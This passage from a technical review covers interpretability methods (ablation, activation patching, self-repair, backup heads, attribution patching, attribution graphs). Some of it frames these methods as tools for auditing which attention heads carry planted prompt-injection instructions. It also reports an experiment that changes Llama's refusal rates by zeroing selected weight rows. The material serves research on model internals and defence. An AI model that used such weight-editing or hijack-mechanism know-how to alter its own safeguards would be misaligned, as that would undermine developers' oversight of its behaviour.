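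Quirke tested this by moving the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. But an activation from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it more, by 1.338. The patch had moved general information about the source prompt, and there was no sign that it had moved the operation. Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer of an operation in any of them. The method did detect some states that are known to transfer, but it might not detect every kind.

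Researchers need the same kind of control before claiming that a head carries "the planted instruction" to the response. If patching the head's activations from a hijacked run into a harmless run makes the harmless run go wrong, they should also patch in its activations from a run whose email contains a different instruction.

### What to put in a head's place

To remove a head, a researcher still has to put something where its output was. There are three common choices:

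- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. It is the simplest choice, but zero is arbitrary, and the head may never produce anything like it in normal use.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt, so it amounts to patching in a corrupted activation.

Miller and colleagues explain that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. This can be useful, because it leaves general abilities such as grammar alone, but it also means that the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Suppose a researcher averages a head's output over a hundred emails that all contain a planted instruction. The average still includes any signal that such an instruction is present, so the ablation removes only the details of what each one asks for. Even if the model still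 obeys, the head may be essential to the hijack.

Replacing a head's output with zeros sometimes has a similar effect to replacing it with its average. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced its performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Both methods reduced general abilities by only 1.0%. Removing five random heads reduced GSM8K performance by 6.0%.

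Miller and colleagues found that the choice of replacement value can matter a great deal when researchers test a circuit, a set of components proposed to explain a behaviour. This is one of six choices they list. The others are how finely to divide the model, whether to change a component's whole output or only one of its connections, which token positions to change, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They found that no two of the seven well-known studies they compared had made the same set of choices, and that small changes of method strongly affected how faithful a given circuit appeared. They conclude that a circuit's score partly reflects the researchers' method, because the type of ablation helps to define the task the circuit must perform.

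Li and colleagues checked the heads they had identified for this problem. They kept each set of heads fixed and tried eight combinations of replacement rules, drawn from three ways of removing the heads' outputs and five ways of patching them. Under the least favourable rule, removing the outputs still eliminated 52% to 81% of the effect, and patching them reproduced 57% to 84% of it. The heads clearly mattered under every rule tried, but some sets met the researchers' success thresholds under one rule and missed them under another. Anyone making a safety claim that depends on passing a fixed threshold should therefore report results under several rules.

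### Self-repair

Removing a head that matters often does less harm than its direct effect would suggest. We would expect at least as much harm, because the model loses what the head added to the output and later components lose whatever they took from it. Wang and colleagues first noticed this gap in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification. When they removed the heads that copy the right name, other heads took over.

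McGrath and colleagues studied the effect in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact:

1. They ran a prompt and measured the direct effect of every layer on the logit of the model's preferred answer.
2. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts.
3. They measured every layer's direct effect again. Any change in a later layer was a response to the removal.

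They saw two kinds of response. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less once the ablated attention layer was no longer raising it. In the middle layers, where the responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

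#### Repair of single heads

Removing a whole layer is a large change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead, and did so on a million tokens of ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

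Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text lowers this direct effect by about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who measured only the fall in the logit would see 40% of the head's direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads, across models of several sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

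Part of the repair has a surprisingly mundane source. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so *S* falls to a new value *S′*, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

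For the head with a direct effect of 0.5, if the correct token's logit was 15 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale would account for nearly all the repair in the example, even if no other component changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling contributes around 30%, which they treat as a rough indication. They give the figure both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the repair. Zero ablation can make the rescaling especially strong. Zeroing one head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding *S* fixed.

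Individual MLP neurons accounted for more of the repair. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. By the definition above, the model has repaired 0.7*x*. But the head's net contribution was only 0.3*x*, so here the ablation measures it correctly and the direct effect overstates it. Researchers therefore can't tell from a gap between the two measurements alone which one is misleading.

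Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is often tolerable for finding circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. Partial repair is a bigger problem for a safety claim that rests on a null result, such as the claim that a certain head plays no part in obeying planted instructions. Removing the head could have a small effect because the head is irrelevant, or because something else took its place.

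### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like repair was already there before the removal. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers then set these core neurons to a range of values, which they call doses. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between the two.

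On this scale, zero ablation is a different experiment for different neurons. The table gives the dose for the true statement, using made-up activations.

| Activation on the true statement | Activation on the false statement | Dose when zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 |

Zeroing erases the neuron's signal in the first row, reverses it in the second and reverses it more strongly in the third. With mean and resample ablation, the size of the change also depends on the data. Two experiments that both "remove" a component can therefore remove different amounts of its signal, which may explain some of the disagreement between methods.

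Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much each of 81 downstream directions (mostly single neurons) contributed to the verdict at different doses. They propose a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here λ is the dose, $\text{own}_r$ is what direction *r* contributes when the core has no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. When $\gamma_r$ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core's signal even in the untouched model. Weakening the core weakens this opposition, and an experimenter who sees only the result may mistake the change for a new compensating response.

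The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 directions, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. This shows that these directions respond to the core, but not that the response is linear. Better evidence for linearity is that lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two others with a typical error of 9% of the direction's range. However, those two doses lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might have predicted the responses as well. The researchers chose the directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Rescaling of the residual stream explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, but the two teams studied different components and tasks.

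#### Removing a circuit to find its backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of removing attention heads together with their backups. In GPT-2 small, three heads do most of the copying of the correct name in the indirect object task. Removing all three lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

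In the intact model, the backups are hard to tell apart from heads that do nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that for a completely dormant backup, no score based on testing components one at a time in the intact model can make the distinction. They therefore measure each head twice. They remove it from the intact model and record the change in output, then remove it from a model that has already lost the main heads. The score is the growth in its effect:

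$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after the main heads}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. A head that always matters gets no credit for that, since its effect is large both times.

This score had a 0.941 chance of ranking a random known backup above a random non-backup head (its AUROC), compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. But only 8 of the 141 candidates were backups, and other heads often ranked among them, so the average precision was 0.557.

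The best control in the study tested whether any equally harmful removal would reveal the same backup heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that most closely matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets gave an AUROC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular rather than to damage in general.

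The method requires a known set of main heads, and it can't show that a backup was truly inactive before the ablation. Suppose a head follows Ahmad and colleagues' line with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. It contributes 0 at a dose of +1, 1 at a dose of 0 and 2 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who measured only the intact and ablated models would see an inactive head become active, although its response to the missing signal never changed. Ahmad and colleagues found straight-line counterweights in seven of the ten heads they could test in this same GPT-2 circuit.

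A developer might try to stop a model from carrying out planted instructions by removing the heads that seem responsible. The developer should then repeat the search in the edited model, because heads that looked irrelevant before the removal may now matter.

### A misplaced hook and 1,000 matched draws

Huang found a more basic problem in some existing code. Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a piece of code that intercepts a model's activations and changes them. In GPT-2, each layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, and a single output projection then mixes them. The hook in the existing code zeroed a head-sized slice after the projection, when every number in the slice could contain contributions from all 12 heads. It therefore removed part of each head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The hook belongs before the projection, where each head still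 has its own slice.

Huang removed each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small in both ways and compared the results. The task was to continue a repeated list, so that after "apple river stone cloud. apple river stone" the model should write "cloud". The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and again the top five didn't overlap. This mistake is worrying because the faulty code produces a ranking that looks normal.

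#### Floors and ceilings

The choice of measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right. When accuracy is that high, removing a head can greatly lower the probability the model gives the correct answer without changing its output. On the comparison task, simple addition, the model got nothing right, so its accuracy couldn't fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

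Safety tests often have the same problem. If an attack succeeds every time, removing a head could weaken the hijack considerably and still leave the success rate at 100%.

#### Controls for damage and for specificity

With the hook in the right place, Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the 200 copying prompts and tested them on the other half. The ranking was stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between the halves. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, or cut its probability by about a third.

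For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029. Another 1,000 sets, drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, averaged 0.051. No random set had as large an effect as the chosen five. Counting the chosen set as one more draw gives a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for each comparison, which is the lowest possible with 1,000 draws. This is good evidence that these heads matter more to copying than other heads, including others in the same layers.

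This result doesn't show that the heads are specialized for copying. Huang measured specificity by subtracting the heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying, and the difference was 0.139. Removing the heads must therefore have lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27, roughly two-thirds of the effect on copying, even though the model couldn't do addition. Random sets of heads were at least as specific 7.8% of the time (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to reporting one larger run with 500 prompts per task. In that run, removing the chosen heads again hurt copying more than removing either kind of random draw, but their specificity fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

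General damage is a plausible explanation, since four of the five heads are in the first two layers and all later layers depend on those. DistilGPT2 did show specificity, at 0.492 out of a total effect of 0.586 (p = 0.001). Addition is also an awkward comparison, because it's unclear what a small change in the probability of the right sum means for a model that never produces it. A task that the model can do but that doesn't involve copying would have been a better test.

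An effect should also hold on new kinds of input. Li and colleagues tested this with eight heads they had chosen using only strings of symbols. They removed these heads while the model read sixteen short reports and judged which of two states had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers and 15.2 when they removed heads chosen using the reports. About half of the effect carried over to the reports. But both tasks asked for a yes or a no, so the heads may help produce that answer and have little to do with weighing evidence.

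### Combinations the model never produces

Like a knockout, removing or patching a head can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. This is most obvious when zeros replace the head's output, but it can happen even when every replacement value comes from a real prompt. Grant and colleagues give a simple geometric proof. Suppose a model's normal states, described by two numbers, fill a circle of radius *r*. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), which is √2 *r* from the centre and so outside the circle. Swapping coordinates will eventually produce states like this for almost any shape. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, because any combination of normal values is then itself normal.

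Patching one head does the same thing on a larger scale, because it combines that head's output from one prompt with the other heads' outputs from another. If two heads' outputs always agree in normal use, a patch can make them disagree, and later layers may respond in ways that reveal little about ordinary behaviour. One rule in Li and colleagues' audit drew each head's replacement from a separate prompt, which breaks up outputs that normally occur together, while another took all the replacements from the same prompt, which keeps those outputs together among the chosen heads.

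Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from normal activations matters depends on what is being claimed. A departure that doesn't affect the output can't invalidate a claim about the output, but it could invalidate one about what an intermediate layer computes. They also tested a remedy for interventions that researchers train to find a concept inside a model. Adding a penalty for straying from normal activations kept the altered activations of a 7-billion-parameter model closer to normal, and the intervention worked as well as before. They offer this as a first step, and it wouldn't help with an ordinary ablation, which involves no training.

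### Statistical tests and guarantees

Random draws like Huang's show whether the chosen heads are unusual, and testing on new prompts guards against heads that only looked good in the search. Li and colleagues also reran their whole search 99 times after randomly swapping the labels of the prompts with many and few Bs. None of these searches found heads that scored as well as those from the original search, which gives p = 0.01. They could do this for only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols, because the others repeated a single pair of prompts, and rerunning a prompt adds no evidence.

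Asiaee proposes attaching formal guarantees to patching and ablation results. The researcher first states which prompts and which interventions the claim covers, and scores each test between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance and draws them independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this requires 738 tests.

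The formula fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, which is a natural way to work. Asiaee also gives margins that hold simultaneously at every point in the experiment. The simplest version needs many tests, with a margin of about 0.11 after 738. A refined version that takes advantage of low variation in the results needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. The method also lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures, as long as they give those tests less weight in the average.

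Stating what a claim covers may be the most useful part of the proposal. A circuit might remain faithful when researchers swap 10% of its components but not when they swap half, and a single faithfulness score with no description of the interventions would not show this. However, the guarantee applies only to the quantity the researcher measured. Huang's misplaced hook could have produced a narrow, valid interval around the wrong number. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts come from the stated distribution, and an attacker has an incentive to choose prompts that don't.

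## Attribution scores checked against interventions

Ablation and patching require at least one extra run of the model for every component a researcher tests. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports timings for a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train other models to write better ones. Patching its 64 attention layers and MLPs one at a time took about 30 minutes for a single pair of responses, while computing attribution scores took about 10 seconds. Researchers therefore often use attribution scores to estimate what an intervention would do. These estimates range from excellent to worthless, and it is hard to tell which are good without running at least a few of the interventions.

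### How the scores work

Most attribution scores start from a gradient, the output's sensitivity to a small change in an input. Gradient times input multiplies this by the input's distance from a baseline $x'$, such as zero:

$$(x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

This score equals the effect of removing the input if the function is a straight line. But suppose the output rises with the input until it reaches 1 and then stays there, so that $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient and the score are both zero, yet removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0.

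Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input:

$$(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. This requires one gradient computation for every step along the path. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient times input dates from 2017, and gradient scores of this kind can be unreliable approximations of causal effects.

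Attention weights saturate in much the same way. *AtP* (2024) points out that when only one token's key changes, the softmax becomes an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose a planted word scores 6 points higher than the only other token, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Lowering its score by 6 would cut the weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015. To fix this, the paper recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. The gradient at the starting point also predicts little of the increase when a very small weight becomes large. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes, a small weight α becomes large only once the token's score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

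Direct attribution to the output doesn't need a gradient. A reward model's score is a fixed vector *w* multiplied by the final residual stream, plus a constant. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score splits into one term for each component:

$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\bigl(w\cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w\cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\bigr) + b$$

Each term measures the component's direct effect on the reward.

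Attribution patching estimates the total effect of activation patching. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, records each component's activations *a* and *a′*, and computes the gradient of the output measure *M* once. The estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a M$$

A single backward pass gives this estimate for every component in the model. The estimate has the same weakness as gradient times input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that where the gradient is close to zero, the estimate will be small even if the activation matters a lot.

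### How close attribution patching comes

In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) plotted attribution estimates for the connections between components against the effects of actually patching them. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance and tended to be about twice as large as the real effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in five model families. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a share of the range of true effects. It ran from 7% to 69%, depending on the model and the task. They also derived a correction from the next term of the Taylor expansion:

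$$\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

The Hessian *H* describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Computing the correction takes one more backward pass. The correction can overshoot when the patch is large, so Zhang and Wang also split the path into five shorter steps and corrected each one. The table shows errors for attention heads on two kinds of task.

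| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 69% | 66% | 64% |

The correction works well for indirect objects but barely helps with factual recall. This is odd, because it should converge on the exact effect with enough steps. Integrated gradients should too, but with ten steps it also left a 64% error for Pythia-410M on factual recall. Either these paths need many more steps, or the patches measured something slightly different from what the formula estimates.

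Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A fix at the component, such as recomputing one softmax, can therefore remove only part of the error.

These errors can hide important heads. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects, one head ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A list of the top twenty heads to patch, chosen by attribution score, would have left it out. Zhang and Wang propose dividing the size of the correction by that of the original estimate, and distrusting estimates for which this ratio is high. For Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about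 a third of those were that far off.

Good results on one model don't necessarily carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and compared the effect that attribution patching estimated for each layer's attention output with the effect of actually patching it. The correlation between the two was 0.946 for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. When the altered words were directions, attribution patching estimated effects of about zero for several of π0.5's layers, while actual patching had strongly negative effects. The type of task and the alterations were the same for both models, so validating the method on GR00T would not have revealed that it fails on π0.5.

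Attribution methods can agree with one another without tracking causal influence well. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) scored 116 features inside GPT-2 small for their influence on sentiment, using gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the others. The three rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effects measured by intervention. The scores were even worse at predicting whether a feature pushed the output towards positive or negative words. Some of the disagreement may arise because the scores explained a small classifier that read GPT-2's features, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

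### Direct attribution in reward models

Nadaf tested direct attribution on two open-weight, 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Nadaf ranked the 64 attention layers and MLPs in each model by attribution, and again by how much the reward changed after replacing each one's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one. The table gives the rank correlations between the two rankings.

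| Quality the responses differ in | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These numbers would be close to 1 if attribution predicted the effects of patching well. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the highest attribution but almost no effect when patched. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.3 reward units, but its attribution was unremarkable.

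The main limitation is that Nadaf ran the patches on only one preference pair for each quality, so each correlation describes a single example. The attribution results cover many more pairs, and the last MLP was among the ten highest-scoring components for at least 192 of 200 pairs for every model and quality tested. But we don't know whether patching would disagree with attribution as much on the other pairs.

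Direct attribution and patching also measure different quantities. Direct attribution excludes a layer's effects through later layers, so early layers tend to score low even if the whole computation depends on them. Because the patches replaced a layer's output at every token and the two responses are different texts, patching the first MLP changes much of the input to every later layer. The results are good evidence that direct attribution can't substitute for patching. They provide little evidence about attribution patching, which is meant to estimate the same quantity as patching.

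Nadaf explains the weak effect of late MLPs by redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the loss. This can't be right for the last MLP, since only a normalization step comes after it. The last MLP may add a similar amount to the reward of both responses, in which case swapping its outputs between them would change little. Whatever the reason, a developer who wanted to change what Skywork rewards could easily waste effort editing its last three MLPs.

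### Finding neurons to remove

The evidence is more favourable when researchers use attribution to select neurons in bulk. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth et al., 2026) compared ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, and setting the row to zero removes that number. The paper tested integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) against simpler rankings, such as each row's average activation. LRP passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the components.

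The first experiment removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important in Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was then 98 with integrated gradients, 830 with LRP and 66 with a combination of the two, against about 140,000 with average activation. Attribution was clearly better at finding rows the model could do without. Even with the combined ranking, though, average accuracy on eight tests was only 39% after removal, where guessing gets about 28%.

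A highly reproducible ranking can still be wrong. Average activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 text samples as from 128, with a correlation of 0.994. LRP's rankings were the least stable of those compared, with a correlation of 0.913, but LRP was far better at identifying what mattered.

#### The refusal test

Eswar and colleagues then asked whether attribution could find the rows responsible for a specific behaviour. Using matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they measured how strongly the model favoured openings such as "I must decline" over ones such as "Sure". They looked for rows that pushed towards compliance more on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones, while avoiding rows important to language in general. If these rows promote compliance, removing them should make the model refuse.

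The unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused between 2% and 49% of the harmful prompts, depending on the topic. The table shows refusals after removing the rows that LRP selected, and after removing the same number of random rows from each layer.

| Topic of harmful prompts | LRP's rows removed | Random rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
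| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The random rows came from the same layers, so LRP must have identified particular rows, not just the right layers. Removing rows by average activation had the opposite of the intended effect, cutting refusals on hate from 49% to 12%.

The edits had large side effects. After the edits for hate and crime, the models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, but refusals on a harder set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal prompts, the method had to remove so many rows that the model could no longer solve the maths problems at all. The selection method and the classifier that counted refusals both relied on typical refusal phrases, which could have inflated the results. The edits for hate and crime transferred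 to a separate benchmark of harmful requests, where the models refused 76% to 98%, so the models probably learned more than a new opening phrase.

The test shows that removing these rows is enough to produce refusals, but not that they are the only rows that would work or that they make up the mechanism of refusal. LRP and integrated gradients both succeeded, even though their lists of the top 1% of rows had only 3% to 6% of rows in common. One of many interchangeable sets of rows is enough for someone who wants an edit that works, but it is a poor explanation of how the model decides to refuse.

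### Learning how much to trust each head

Attention weights can also serve as the raw material for a score. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to estimate how much each part of a prompt influences a response. Averaging attention over all heads does this well for some models and badly for others, and they suspected that the average gives useless heads as much say as useful ones. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

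$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,\,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head *h* in layer *ℓ* pays to source *s*, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients come from interventions:

1. Take 2,000 example prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each one, block attention to a random half of the source tokens, and record how probable the original response still is. Repeat this 32 times with different tokens.
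3. Fit the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens predict these probabilities as well as possible.

After that, scoring a new response needs no interventions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on three models with up to 8 billion parameters by removing the five highest-scoring sources and by predicting the effect of removing random sets of sources. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and a gradient method. It performed about as well as fitting a separate model to each response, which takes at least 32 runs per response. It worked even for Phi-3.5-mini, for which average attention did badly.

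Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Running the model 32 times for each response would take the same number for 2,000 responses, so AT2 uses less compute overall once someone has more than about 2,000 responses to analyse. After training, each new attribution takes less than half the time of a single run.

AT2 also handles repeated information better than removing one token at a time. Suppose a prompt contains two copies of an instruction, and either is enough to produce the response. Removing one copy changes nothing, so single removals would give both a score of zero. If each copy is instead removed with probability one half, the response always occurs when the first copy is present and occurs half the time when it is absent. A linear fit then gives each copy a score of 0.5, which fairly describes two interchangeable causes.

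Coefficients fitted to general instructions did about as well as those fitted to the task itself. However, the tests used news articles, questions about documents, reasoning problems and opinion surveys. An attacker's text may influence the response through heads that seldom matter on such material, and the fit would have given those heads little weight.

### Allowing for redundancy in the gradient

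Redundancy also misleads gradients, as Edin and colleagues proved for tokens that supply the same information. To allow for this, they built a corrected form of backpropagation called GIM. They leave the model's ordinary run unchanged and alter three things when they compute the gradient:

- They flatten the softmax by dividing its scores by 2. If two tokens with the same information have scores of 5 and a third token has a score of 0, the third token's weight rises from 0.3% to 3.9%. The gradient then registers what would happen if attention moved away from both useful tokens at once.
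- They treat the scale factor in each normalization step as a constant, which removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair.
- They halve the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4 times the input and a key is 5 times the input, then an input of 3 gives a product of 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient method estimates 360, because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key.

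GIM averaged 2.13 on a public benchmark for finding circuits. The next best method that the researchers could run on every model and task scored 1.56, and ordinary attribution patching scored 0.93. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts the behaviour, GIM did only about as well as integrated gradients.

The softmax correction, which addresses a real redundancy in attention, seems to contribute the least to these gains. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn on the related task of scoring the words of a prompt. For one model and dataset, the faithfulness score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax correction, to 0.37 without the fixed normalization and to 0.09 without the halving. In many other cases, dropping the softmax correction made little difference or helped.

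Zhang and Wang also tested GIM and found it worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on indirect objects, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. The two results are compatible, because Zhang and Wang measured the effect of patching one head at a time, while GIM estimates the effect of changing several interacting parts together. A score's accuracy depends on which intervention it is supposed to replace. Plain attribution patching is the better choice for predicting the effect of editing a single head, while GIM is probably better for finding every component that helps to carry a planted instruction, including those with backups.

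### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph extends these scores to a whole computation. Its nodes are features at particular tokens and layers, and each link gives the estimated contribution of one feature to a later one. Researchers at Anthropic published a widely used version in 2025. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) follows their definition and describes the method. To build a graph, researchers run the model on a prompt and then freeze every nonlinear operation, including the attention weights, at its values from that run. The frozen model is linear, so they can compute exactly how much of each feature's signal reaches every later feature. They then keep only the features that account for 80% of the contribution to the output.

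These graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so a laboratory audit that uses them in this form takes the attention weights as given. Newer work still does the same. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) freezes the nonlinearities when it builds its graphs with a public circuit-tracing library. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, acknowledges that the graph shows where information flows through attention but doesn't explain why the model attends where it does, and adds that earlier work on language models had the same restriction.

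A feature can influence what a head copies or where it attends, but a graph with frozen attention leaves out the second kind of influence. If a planted instruction works by drawing a head's attention away from the user's request, the graph will show what the head copied from the planted text but not what made the head attend to it.

A graph computed with frozen attention weights omits more in some cases than in others. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that patching a model's whole state at one position still had 90% of its effect when attention weights were frozen, so little of that effect depended on changes in attention. A frozen graph would omit much more in the persuasion experiment by Sun and colleagues, where the persuasive passage affected the head mainly by changing where it attended.

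Some researchers have tried to fill the gap by explaining the attention scores. Because queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) can split a score into contributions from pairs of features. If the residual streams at tokens *i* and *j* are sums of features $u_a$ and $v_b$, then, leaving out the constant scaling,

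$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{a,\,b} u_a^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, v_b$$

For example, a large term might show that a head attends to a sentence because a "looking for an instruction" feature at one token matches an "instruction" feature at another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also examines why a model attended to a given token.

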